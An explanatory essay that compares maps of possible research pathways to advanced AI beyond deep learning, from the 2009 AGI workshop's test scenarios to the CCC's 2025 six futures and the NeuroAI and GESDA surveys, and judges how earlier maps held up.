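# Mapping alternative research pathways to advanced AI beyond current deep learning

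## What is a map of research pathways to advanced AI, and why draw one?

A map of research pathways to advanced AI is a document that describes how several lines of research might each lead to machines more capable than today's. Scientific societies, think tanks and public funders write such maps. Some maps take human-level AI as the goal, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. (Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in nearly the same sense, and definitions of both vary.) Others only describe where the next large advance might come from. A pathway is a group of related techniques or research programmes with a common goal and some account of how to reach it.

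The best recent example is *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, July 2025), written on behalf of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a committee of the Computing Research Association that promotes long-range computing research. The paper describes six candidates for what might come after deep learning, the method behind chatbots and most other current AI. They are neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. Readers need to know what deep learning is before considering what might follow it.

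### How a deep-learning model learns

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces the method with the task of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high is stored as 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The model has to turn these into one answer, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. It does this with layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons because they loosely resemble the ones in brains. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and puts the sum through a nonlinear function, such as a smooth step that climbs from 0 to 1. Hanada shows that without the nonlinear function, two layers are equivalent to one, so there is no point in stacking them. The weights and a few similar constants are the model's parameters.

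At the start the parameters are more or less arbitrary, and so are the answers. In each round of training, the computer runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and measures how wrong the answers are with a formula called the loss. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges that parameter in the direction that lowers it. Each parameter θ changes to θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss and ε, the learning rate, scales the step. Hanada compares this to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. The ball ends up in a hollow, which may not be the deepest one. Afterwards the developers test the model on pictures that were not used in training, because a network with enough parameters could memorise the training pictures.

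Programmers never specify what the layers should look for. In an image model, the first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

A large language model learns the same way, from text instead of pictures. The input is the start of a passage and the correct answer is the word that follows, so nobody has to label the data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism weighs which parts of the passage matter most. After this first stage, developers adapt the model by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding good outputs. A "foundation model" is any large model that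 developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

### What scaling adds

Scaling means improving a model with more computation, more data and more parameters while keeping the basic method. The first three models in OpenAI's GPT series, all trained mainly to predict the next word, show the effect. GPT-1 had a little over 100 million parameters and trained on some 7,000 unpublished books, and OpenAI had to fine-tune it separately for each task. GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters and 8 million documents from the internet, showed some ability on tasks it hadn't been trained for, though Hanada reports that it got only about 4% right on a test of factual questions. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

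Researchers describe the gains with scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the model size, the amount of data or the computation, L∞ is a floor the loss cannot go below, and α determines how fast the loss approaches that floor. The loss falls slowly as C grows. In the early language-model measurements that Hanada discusses, which fitted the curve without a floor, α was 0.076 for parameters, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5%. Halving the loss would have taken roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. For computation, α was 0.050, so halving the loss would have taken about a million times more computation.

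Developers accepted this apparently poor bargain for two reasons. First, the loss is an average per word, so small gains compound. Lowering it by 0.05 makes a thousand-word text e^50 times more probable under the model, a factor with 22 digits. Second, the loss is predictable. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, a researcher can fit the curve to many small, cheap training runs and forecast the loss of a far larger run before paying for it. Such forecasts are valuable because leading runs cost about $500 million in computation alone, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

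It still forecasts loss, though, and predicting ability from loss is less reliable. Particular skills can appear abruptly while the overall curve stays smooth. The curves also depend on the conditions of measurement, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a theorem. Researchers have already had to correct one scaling law. The first analysis implied that models should grow much faster than their datasets as computing power increased, but a later analysis found that the two should grow together. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, supported the later finding. It beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same amount of compute because it was trained on four times as much text.

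The recipe has also changed. The computation used to train the largest models has risen about fivefold a year, but since January 2025 a growing share of the improvement has come from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. These changes matter for reading maps because they show that deep learning can change a good deal and still be deep learning. Whether more computation and these newer methods will be enough for human-level AI is a separate dispute.

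### Paradigms, and why the next one is hard to see

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean a set of methods and assumptions that guides most research in a field for a time. Jensen and colleagues count four in AI since the field's modern start in 1956. In symbolic processing, programs manipulated symbols according to explicit logical rules. Knowledge-based systems added the knowledge of human experts. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Statistical machine learning relied less on handwritten rules and instead fitted formulas to data, like fitting a straight line to a scatter of points. Deep networks, the fourth paradigm, have dominated since the early 2010s. According to Jensen and colleagues, each paradigm was announced as the start of a new age, produced useful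 applications, and gave way to something that built on it.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the history differently, into three foundational paradigms (symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning), with no separate place for knowledge-based systems. The difference matters because Jensen and colleagues base their forecast on this history. They call an eventual paradigm shift "virtually inevitable", mainly because it has happened before. Two or three past transitions make another plausible but not inevitable, and they give very little indication of when it would happen.

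The past does support the more modest claim that people inside a paradigm are bad at spotting what will replace it. Jensen and colleagues give three reasons. The people who make a paradigm dominant naturally advertise what it can do, and its limits come to light later. Once it works, researchers are busy exploiting it and have little time to ask what comes next. And successors are very hard to identify in advance, often looking obvious only after the old paradigm's limits and the new one's benefits have both become clear.

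Neural networks are a good example. As *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the publication Transformer, recounts, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, in the late 1950s. The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971 the approach had lost out to hand-coded rules. A single perceptron can only separate cases with a straight line, so it can't compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true", though two layers of perceptrons can do it easily. The approach that eventually won was therefore available almost from the start, but in a form that gave sensible observers little reason to expect it to win.

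The CCC paper gives three reasons for describing possible successors. Concrete descriptions show the value of research programmes that explore alternatives as well as exploiting the current paradigm. They help researchers aim for revolutionary advances instead of incremental ones. They also counter the belief, which the paper attributes to parts of the public and some policymakers, that "AI is done, except for the scaling." As one source of this belief, the paper cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, a much larger claim than a scaling law for loss.

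The first of these reasons is also a case for research money. *Envisioning the Next AI Revolution Beyond Current Paradigms* (Gill, 2025), the CCC's announcement of the paper, appeared on a blog whose masthead lists working with funding organisations among the CCC's goals. The people drawing this map therefore have a stake in the exploration they call for, though their argument may well be right. They point out that government funding sustained neural-network research for decades before it succeeded.

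The two sets of reasons are also in tension. If successors are usually obvious only afterwards, a list written beforehand will probably miss some. Jensen and colleagues accept this. They require a future to be possible, "but not necessarily likely", and allow that the next shift may be toward a paradigm nobody has foreseen.

### Five kinds of document

That modesty is typical of vision papers like the CCC's, which describe what is possible. People often read them for other purposes, so it helps to distinguish them from four similar kinds of document.

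A roadmap shows the order in which things should happen, so it needs milestones and a sequence or schedule. The CCC and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published one in 2019, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. A survey of researchers records what they believe. For example, AAAI's 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research surveyed the association's members. A forecast estimates how likely something is to happen by a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. A funding call describes the work a funder is willing to fund. SPRIND, a German public innovation agency, is running a competition called *Next Frontier AI*, which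 it says has a budget of €125 million. It invites teams to look for "the next S-curve" of AI and rules out incremental improvements to existing designs.

The kinds overlap in practice, and one document often draws on another. Mistakes come from treating an answer to one question as an answer to a different one. For instance, a forecaster can infer from quantum AI's place among the CCC's six futures that a panel of computer scientists thought it possible and could name a technical reason to pursue it, but not how likely it is. The panel calls the idea "still somewhat speculative".

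### What "beyond deep learning" can mean

Maps of alternatives share a phrase, or some variant of it, that has at least three meanings.

"Beyond current deep learning" can mean AI with no neural networks. The infection-diagnosis program of the 1970s, for example, consisted entirely of rules that people wrote, with no weights or training. Few current proposals go so far, though the quantum search and optimisation methods among the CCC's futures would not need a neural network.

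Going beyond current deep learning can mean adding something to neural networks. Neuro-symbolic AI, for example, combines a neural network that recognises patterns with a symbolic part that reasons by explicit logic. The symbolic part can be used to remove a language model's statements that contradict known facts.

"Beyond current deep learning" can also mean deep learning without today's language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is still a neural network that learns from data, but it predicts a compressed, abstract summary of a scene rather than the next word of a text.

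The sources mix these freely. Transformer groups neurosymbolic AI with world models and reinforcement learning as rivals to scaling, although LeCun's version of a world model would still use deep learning. Jensen and colleagues mix them even more. Their multi-agent future consists of teams of specialised agents, a "planner", a "coder" and a "critic", but one of the works they cite for it is Anthropic's account of a research system it had already built from language models, so this pathway hardly goes beyond current deep learning. They also treat networks with the laws of physics built in as a near-term advance within the current paradigm, but list neuro-symbolic AI as a new one. Both supplement a network with outside knowledge, so it is not obvious where the line between them runs.

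Even a single term, such as the now fashionable "world model", can cover more than one of these meanings. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, introduces the idea through peekaboo, the game in which babies learn that things they can't see still exist. Most of the new money is going into neural networks that learn such regularities from video and other sensory data. But when LeCun promoted the idea at a Paris summit, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied, in IBM Think's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that AI had used world models since the 1950s, long before deep learning.

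The ambiguity matters most when people cite experts. A researcher who says that language models will not reach human-level AI gives a reason to consider the third meaning, and perhaps the second. LeCun's doubts about language models, for example, are no evidence that neural networks must be replaced.

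## What did earlier maps produce, and how have they held up?

The CCC published its six futures in 2025, so it is too early to check them against events, but older maps can be checked. One came out of a small workshop in 2009. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes the workshop as the only systematic attempt, as of 2019, to map the technical landscape of human-level AI.

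### The 2009 workshop

Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised the meeting at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville that October. They hoped to produce a series of milestones along an agreed path from the AI of the day to human-level AI, so that people could measure progress step by step. The thirteen experts who took part were all chosen because human-level AI was their main research interest, whereas the field had largely settled for "narrow" systems that do one thing well. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), the published account of the workshop, gives as the classic case IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov but would have needed substantial reprogramming to do anything else.

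The group adopted a goal that Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, had proposed in 2005. Nilsson argued that with human-level AI, machines could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He had in mind general-purpose systems that start with a limited set of built-in abilities and that people can then teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose programs.

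Agreeing on a starting point was harder, because each approach to AI assumes a different one. The group eventually drew a grid based on child psychology. The vertical axis follows Jean Piaget, who thought that children pass through four stages. Infants learn to perceive and move (up to about age 2), young children learn to represent things in memory, pictures and words (2 to 6), older children master basic logic and arithmetic (6 to adolescence), and adolescents begin to reason deductively and to think about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development. Its three labels are internalisation (a child first thinks aloud, then silently), the zone of proximal development (what a child can do with help but not yet alone) and the tools of intellectual adaptation (books, calculators and other tools a culture hands down).

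The vertical axis works better than the horizontal one. Piaget's stages come in order, so higher on the grid means later in childhood. Vygotsky's three ideas are not obviously stages, since a child can use picture books while still learning to think silently. This makes it hard to say what a position further to the right means.

The group placed seven test scenarios on this grid. They use "scenario" to mean a set of tasks plus the environment in which a system has to do them. The article describes six under their own headings and puts the seventh, Nilsson's employment test, at the top of the grid as the goal.

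| Scenario | What the system has to do | Level of human development |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many different video games, including new ones | All levels |
| Preschool learning | Do what young children do at preschool, as a robot or as a character in a virtual world | Lower middle |
| Story or scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, such as a film sequence, and put a film or cartoon into words | Lower middle to high |
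| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests | Middle to high |
| School learning | Make progress as a student in a real high-school class | Middle to high, with more use of cultural tools |
| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee | High |
| Nilsson's employment test | Learn to do most of the jobs people do for pay | Highest |

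The scenarios also had to cover a checklist that the group adapted from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. It lists eight features of a suitable environment, task and agent, and twelve requirements for the system's design. For example, the environment should be complex and changing, and contain other agents. The system should take on new tasks without reprogramming, work with symbols ("realize a symbol system") and keep learning bit by bit as it operates.

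The workshop never produced a route. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the organisers struggled to get agreement on much, because participants tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research. The organisers eventually compared human-level AI to a mountain peak with many ways up, where nobody at the bottom can tell which is easiest.

Adams and colleagues deliberately left out the order in which abilities should develop, for a technical reason as well as a human one. Researchers using some approaches, including deep learning and robotics modelled on child development, often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and reasoning. Those using logic-based approaches usually assumed the reverse, so any fixed order would have favoured one camp. In *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes thinking about future technologies,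 the participant who proposed the coffee test gave a blunter explanation: "we don't really know how intelligence works".

The result was a map rather than a roadmap because it had no order or schedule. It was also unfinished. The group meant to write a full list of tasks for each scenario, each with its own measure of performance, but the article contains only a few examples.

### The check of 2019

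Ten years later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice looked at how much of the grid AI had caught up with. They wrote that progress on games called 43.75% of it into question. Language models had also improved sharply since the transformer appeared in 2017, and could now manage elementary reading comprehension without any tuning for the task. Counting these models too, they put the total at "arguably" more than 50%.

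The figure of 43.75% is strangely exact for such a rough diagram. They do not show how they calculated it, but it is exactly seven sixteenths, so they probably counted sections of the grid. If so, the figure depends heavily on how the 2009 group happened to draw one shape. Video-game learning spans every level because games range from Pong to Half-Life, so any advance in game-playing puts a large area in question. A robot that made coffee in strangers' kitchens would put a much smaller area in question, although many people would find it more impressive.

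In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and Paradice call it extreme to treat the figures as realistic indicators of progress towards human-level AI, and equally extreme to discount them entirely. In a companion paper, *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, they call the amount of true progress in these areas "debatable". The result also helped the case they make in both papers for a new map made with different techniques, since a new map is easier to justify if the old one is out of date.

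Adams and colleagues had suggested another yardstick, which gives a different picture. They listed 14 broad areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. If a system did well in several of the scenarios, on tests covering half of these areas, its makers could fairly claim very substantial progress. At 90%, they could claim to be almost there. A single system has to do all of this, whereas the 2019 count pools different systems. A program that plays StarCraft and a program that writes text both add to that count, even though neither can do the other's task.

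### The seven scenarios on their own terms

The scenarios are better material for a check than the percentages, because the 2012 article attaches conditions to them.

The video game scenario requires a system to learn a wide range of games, including some that its developers did not know about beforehand, using only the picture, the sound and a controller. The system judges its performance from the score, which the testers convert into a common signal of pleasure or pain. Learning speed also counts. The game-playing systems that Gruetzemacher and Paradice cite relied largely on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. That is close to what the 2009 group had in mind, but one of those systems trained for StarCraft II and another for Go, which is not a video game. They showed that one method could learn many games, whereas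 the scenario requires a single system that can learn games it has never seen. A general-purpose model that can look at a screen and press buttons is a more natural candidate, and the 2009 conditions would still be a fair test for it.

Language models fit the reading scenario best. The evidence for this was thin in 2019, when Gruetzemacher and Paradice had GPT-2 in mind, which was still very weak on factual questions. Its successors read far better, and many also accept pictures, which matters because the scenario begins with picture books, where the pictures often tell most of the story. The scenario then gets harder. On the account that Adams and colleagues use, a good reader must also act as a critic, judging the author's purpose, looking for misinformation and asking whether the book is as good as it could be. Chatbots readily write this kind of criticism, but its quality is much harder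 to score than answers to comprehension questions, and the 2009 group never settled on a measure for it.

Story and scene comprehension requires a system to turn a story into something like a film, and a film into words. Some current models describe video in words and others generate video from a written description, so many of the raw abilities exist. Adams and colleagues also wanted the system to analyse what the story means, so an attractive video that gets the plot wrong would fail. They wanted testers to be able to compare the system with children on identical material. They conceded that the test leaves out any interaction between the system and its surroundings, which some researchers think general intelligence requires.

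The school scenario demands little perception. The system may receive textbooks and classroom events as ready-made symbols, and hidden staff can even interpret speech and gestures for it, as long as the students don't find out. This suits a language model. But the system must also join a real high-school class as an avatar on a big screen, where testers assess how well it solves problems, how it goes about learning, what the students think of it, and whether its presence helps or hinders them. The "grade school level tasks" that Gruetzemacher and Paradice count as progress bear mainly on the problem-solving. In the sample task, the system starts with a few basic concepts and works through a textbook from simple problems to advanced ones. If a language model has trained on much of the internet, its training data may already include the textbook. A good mark might then show what it remembers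 rather than how well it learns, a problem that hardly arose in 2009.

The preschool scenario sits lower on the grid than school, yet neither 2019 paper names it as an area of progress. Some of its tasks are easy to give a language model in writing. In one, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. Psychologists have used puzzles like this for decades, so a model may well have seen the answer. Other tasks need a body, such as one in which a teacher bends a robot into a position, and the robot has to stand up normally and then return to that position from memory.

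By this count, AI has not moved up the grid in the order a child does. Programs learned to read and do schoolwork without ever handling physical objects such as building blocks, probably because developers had an enormous amount of text to train them on and far less data about handling things. The 2009 group arranged the scenarios by stage of childhood but did not claim that machines had to follow that order. Still, anyone who used a scenario's height on the grid to judge how hard it would be for machines would have been wrong.

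The Wozniak test is the most precise of the seven. It is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in 2007 that anyone would ever build a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the workshop's version, the robot starts outside the door, knocks or rings, explains itself and waits for an invitation. It then finds the kitchen, works out how to use the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The householder has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. In one sample task, the robot must realise that it has knocked at the wrong door. In another, it must know or work out that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

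These conditions rule out most of what a company might show in a video, such as a robot making coffee in a kitchen that its engineers set up. The robot also has to explain itself and follow directions like "the coffee's in that cabinet over there", which language models have made easier. Adams and colleagues thought the test would be very hard to cheat on, because programming a robot for every kitchen would cost more than building one that can learn. The post for the Foresight Institute makes a similar argument, that it would be much cheaper to build a coffee machine into the robot. These arguments about cost do not prove that only a generally intelligent machine could pass.

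Nilsson's test is still the goal. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, treats it as even more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets a degree. Nilsson's claim was that machines *could* do most paid work, so the fact that people still do most of it doesn't settle whether the test has been met. Employers may be slow to use a machine that can do a job, or may use one that does it badly. The only way to apply the test is to try systems on a fair sample of jobs, including physical ones, and check that the same system can learn them all. Adams and colleagues worried about a shortcut they called the "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs with a simple mechanism that picks the right one for each task. They didn't want to encourage it,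 though they did not rule it out as a route to human-level AI.

The advances that Gruetzemacher and Paradice cite come from deep reinforcement learning and language models. None comes from OpenCog, NARS or MicroPsi, three designs from the small research community devoted to AGI, although the companion paper suggests that each could be read as its developers' own roadmap.

### Later maps

After 2009, several researchers wrote maps that went into more detail about how a machine might learn. Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni published *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that they knew of no other proposal that described the training of a human-level system from end to end. The machine starts with no knowledge in a simulated "kindergarten", where a teacher scripted entirely by the developers sets it tasks in language and rewards it for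 doing them well. The tasks should be hard enough that the machine has to learn how to learn, but a person who didn't know the language should still be able to do them.

The roadmap was right to put language at the centre, but it also gave rewards much of the teaching role. Today's language models first learn language without a teacher, and rewards come in only late in training. The roadmap was vaguest on the hard parts. Gruetzemacher and Paradice found no concrete proposals in it for long-term memory, for mastering different types of learning, or for combining old skills into new ones.

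*Building machines that learn and think like people* (Lake et al., 2017) lists ingredients rather than steps. Some are abilities that infants have very early, such as a basic grasp of how objects behave and the understanding that other people have thoughts. Others concern learning and include building new ideas out of simpler parts, learning what causes what, and using earlier learning to speed up later learning. A third group concerns using this knowledge quickly enough to act on it. The paper also mentions attention and memory as possible future directions for deep learning, though not among its main ingredients. Attention soon became the central mechanism of the transformer, so this is probably the closest that any of these maps came to naming the method in advance.

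GoodAI, a research company, focused on teaching machines. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) describe intelligence as a search for solutions, and skills as whatever narrows the search. In their example, a newborn child who has to get to the airport has almost no chance of succeeding by trying things at random, but if she learns to crawl, then to walk and then to open doors, each skill makes the next one easier to find. They concluded that a teacher should guide a machine through skills in a sensible order. They also thought that with gradual learning, developers wouldn't have to choose a single overall objective at the start or fix the size of the network in advance.

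Large language models succeeded with nearly the opposite approach. Developers fix the size of the network before the main training run and give it one objective, predicting the next word. The network learns grammar, facts and some arithmetic in the process. This doesn't refute the airport argument, because the people who wrote the training text had already done much of the searching that a newborn acting at random would have to do. GoodAI also planned an AI Roadmap Institute to compare maps like these. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe the institute's own roadmap as a flow chart of how a race to build AGI might unfold, with less about the technology.

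The largest effort came from the Computing Community Consortium and AAAI. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) reports on three workshops with 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partner organisations. More than 500 people attended a town hall on the preliminary version. For each topic, the researchers set a goal for 2040, with milestones after 5, 10 and 15 years.

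Many of its milestones specify a method as well as an ability. After 15 years, for example, AI systems should be able to follow a long and complex sequence of events with many characters, such as a film, "through analogy and abduction". (Abduction is reasoning to the best explanation, such as inferring from a wet windscreen that it has probably rained.) After 10 years, models of cause and effect at the level of high-school science should allow AI systems to read and analyse scientific papers. Language models already summarise papers and answer questions about them, though with mistakes. They do this without a library of such causal models, so whether they have reached the milestone early depends on whether the method counts as part of it.

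The same is true of general knowledge. Gil and Selman put everyday cultural knowledge at around a billion facts and wanted researchers to build open repositories of these facts in a form that machines can reason over. Human experts would help maintain them at first, and after 15 years would step in only a few times a year. Language models instead learned much of this knowledge from their training text and store it in their weights, where it is much harder to inspect or correct. The roadmap's chapter on integrated intelligence, which contains the plan for repositories, does not discuss language models. This is partly because the last workshop ended in January 2019, before OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February. But the report came out in August, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice were already using GPT-2 that year as evidence that the older map was out of date.

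Gil and Selman list uniform systems with no separate modules among the possible ways to organise an intelligent machine, and call the choice an open question. They are firmer in their forecast that even after 20 years AI systems would be "far from having general intelligent capabilities." That forecast runs to 2039, about 13 years from now, but they give no test for it, so people may still disagree then about whether it was right.

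These maps all cover several lines of research or leave the route partly open. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap covers only whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. They distinguish levels of detail the copy might need, from coarse to very fine, and estimate the computing power for each. A single-route map is easier to check because readers can assess separately whether computers are fast enough and whether anyone can scan a brain in enough detail. But it doesn't help them judge whether another route will reach advanced AI first, and language models advanced without brain emulation.

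### Milestones and methods

These maps were better at naming abilities than at naming the methods that would produce them. They deserve only modest credit for the abilities, because almost anyone would list reading, schoolwork and games as things clever machines should do. Loose wording also helped, because when a milestone has no agreed measure, a sympathetic reader can count it as reached even if a sceptic would not.

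The map was partly right about methods. In 2009, Adams and colleagues listed deep learning among the existing approaches to AGI, but they expected it to often start with perception and movement and come to language later. The deep-learning systems that went furthest with language started with text. The checklist for the system's design was also only partly right. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from its prompt is a fair match for the requirement that new tasks need no reprogramming. But its weights stayed fixed, so it did not keep learning as it operated, at least not in the lasting way the checklist seems to intend. People still argue about whether a neural network that predicts words "realizes a symbol system".

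This record supports only limited conclusions because the maps are few and they overlap. The CCC was behind both the 2019 roadmap and the 2025 futures, and the 2016 and 2017 maps appeared when deep learning was already succeeding. The success of language models also doesn't show that knowledge repositories or a simulated kindergarten would have failed with the same money and computing power. Still, the record is a reason to read the CCC's six futures with some care, because most of them are named after a method or a kind of hardware, and earlier mapmakers found those hardest to get right.

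## How do expert bodies survey the alternatives now?

Since the start of 2025, computer scientists, think tanks and a leading AI company have published overviews of alternative paths to advanced AI. The CCC's overview covers the widest range of alternatives and draws on consultations with researchers from across the field.

### Asking the whole field

The CCC formed a Task Force on AI Research Futures to identify and describe what might come next. Nine of its members wrote the July 2025 paper. Seven work at American universities and two at the Computing Research Association, so none came from an AI company.

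The task force gathered ideas in roundtable discussions. The first were with AAAI Fellows, members the association recognizes for a distinguished record, during and shortly after its conference in February and March 2025. Others followed through March with other AI researchers. Participants proposed and discussed research directions while the task force kept revising its definition of a "future". It settled on four criteria, one of which is that a future must include a means of reaching its goal.

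Jensen and colleagues leave out much of what a reader would need to judge this process. They don't say how many people took part, and they name only one participant, AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi. They also don't list the proposals or say which ones the task force rejected. They say that the roundtables influenced the paper, but that its ideas are their own, not those of the people they consulted. So a reader can't tell whether quantum AI, for example, came up at every roundtable or only when the task force met alone. The paper is better evidence of what nine people thought worth describing than of what the field believes. Rossi called the task force's work complementary to the survey-based report of AAAI's own panel.

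Five of the six futures respond to a weakness in current AI. Neuro-symbolic AI is meant to be more reliable and easier to inspect than neural networks alone. Neuromorphic AI would save power by using chips that work more like nervous tissue. Embodied AI would give systems direct experience of the physical world, which language models learn about mostly from human writing. Multi-agent AI would handle complex tasks that a single model struggles with, and human-centred AI would build in the social understanding that people rely on when they work together. Quantum AI instead starts from a new kind of computer that might help.

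Jensen and colleagues warn that the six paradigms are neither mutually exclusive nor comprehensive. For example, a household robot that ran on neuromorphic chips and could read its owner's mood would belong to three of them. Gaps in the list are harder to identify because the paper doesn't name any paradigm that the task force considered and rejected.

The paper describes obstacles for each future but gives no odds, dates or costs. Jensen and colleagues think that returns are shrinking relative to the cost of training, and that good data and energy will be hard to keep supplying. But they expect deep networks to keep improving, with "no clear indication of when these approaches will plateau". They call a paradigm shift virtually inevitable, but it could be two or thirty years away on their account.

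The US National Science Foundation supported the task force with a grant. The paper includes the usual disclaimer that its conclusions don't necessarily reflect the foundation's views.

In October 2025 Jensen and several co-authors discussed the paper in public with people from universities, industry and government. *Exploring What's Next for AI Research* (Hazenbush, 2025) summarises the session, which seems to have been more about the conditions for research than the merits of the six futures. The panel wanted federal support, open access to computing and data, and more room for curiosity. Neuromorphic and embodied AI came up as promising ways to use less energy, which was the closest anyone came to favouring some futures over others. William Regli, one of the nine, wanted researchers to work out "what the hole is, rather than focus on the donut", the hole being the problems that large models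 leave unsolved.

### Asking one part of it

An August 2025 workshop on NeuroAI, meaning AI that draws on neuroscience, consulted a narrower group of people who work on brains, language, robots and brain-like chips. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and identifies who held which views more openly than the CCC did. It includes signed statements from 37 people, among them Yann LeCun, and two lists of the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, one of which was drawn up by students and postdocs.

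The report covers embodiment, language, robotics, learning and neuromorphic engineering, so two of the CCC's six futures appear in it as parts of a single programme. Fellous and colleagues often argue by naming something current AI lacks and describing how animals manage it. Language models, for example, don't keep learning while people use them. According to the report, attempts to change this have damaged what the models first learned. People add to their memories every day and consolidate them in sleep, with very little harm to older ones.

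Fellous and colleagues make similar arguments about movement and energy. The spinal cord reacts within milliseconds while the cortex plans much further ahead, and robots with similarly layered control might be more flexible. Brains also use very little power. The researchers attribute this to the way brains compute with their own physical material, whereas today's language models are simulations running on digital computers.

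Examples from nature prove that a solution exists, but not that the animal's solution is the easiest one to build. As Jensen and colleagues mention, many current AI systems connect a language model to an external memory, which it can use without any change to its weights. This remedy isn't based on sleep, and whether it is good enough is an open question.

Fellous and colleagues' boldest hypothesis is that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. They think so mainly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, people and other animals, have bodies. They also see a clear evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behaviour of humans.

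This argument is weaker than it looks. People and other animals are also made of living cells, but few researchers would conclude from this that general intelligence requires cells. The argument also relies on defining intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Something without a body could hardly meet that definition. A reader who prefers Nilsson's standard, the ability to do most paid work, has less reason to accept the hypothesis, at least for desk jobs.

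The hypothesis is also weaker than it seems, because Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense their surroundings, act on them and have an identity that persists through time. A character in a realistic virtual world could therefore qualify, and so could a language model that controlled one. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be key to the "actual" kind, a distinction that would be very hard to test.

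The report's main text ends with an outlook for the next 5, 10 and 20 or more years, which makes it closer to a roadmap than the CCC paper. But it covers one family of approaches and was written by researchers who belong to that family. They believe now is the right time to act on embodiment, because neuroscientists have collected enormous datasets on behaviour, brain activity and the wiring between neurons. They also want new interdisciplinary training programmes, and they suggest particle physics and the Webb space telescope as models for projects too big for one laboratory. These may be good ideas, but a NeuroAI workshop is poorly placed to judge whether the same money would achieve more on, say, neuro-symbolic AI.

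### Asking for scores

GESDA, a Swiss foundation and public-private partnership in Geneva, asks researchers for ratings as well as ideas. It began in 2019 to help science and diplomacy prepare for the future. Its main product is the Science Breakthrough Radar, which looks 5, 10 and 25 years ahead in fields from fungal biology to economics. According to GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights*, leading researchers from around the world collaborate on the radar, now in its fifth edition.

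The *Alternative AI* page of GESDA's radar names three approaches. The first is neurosymbolic AI, which the CCC also lists. The second, causal AI, tries to learn what causes what, whereas deep learning mostly finds correlations. The third, Bayesian AI, uses probability to represent how uncertain a system should be and to keep it learning as evidence arrives. GESDA concedes that none of them has matched the success of deep learning, and that many researchers expect the abilities deep learning lacks to emerge as its models grow.

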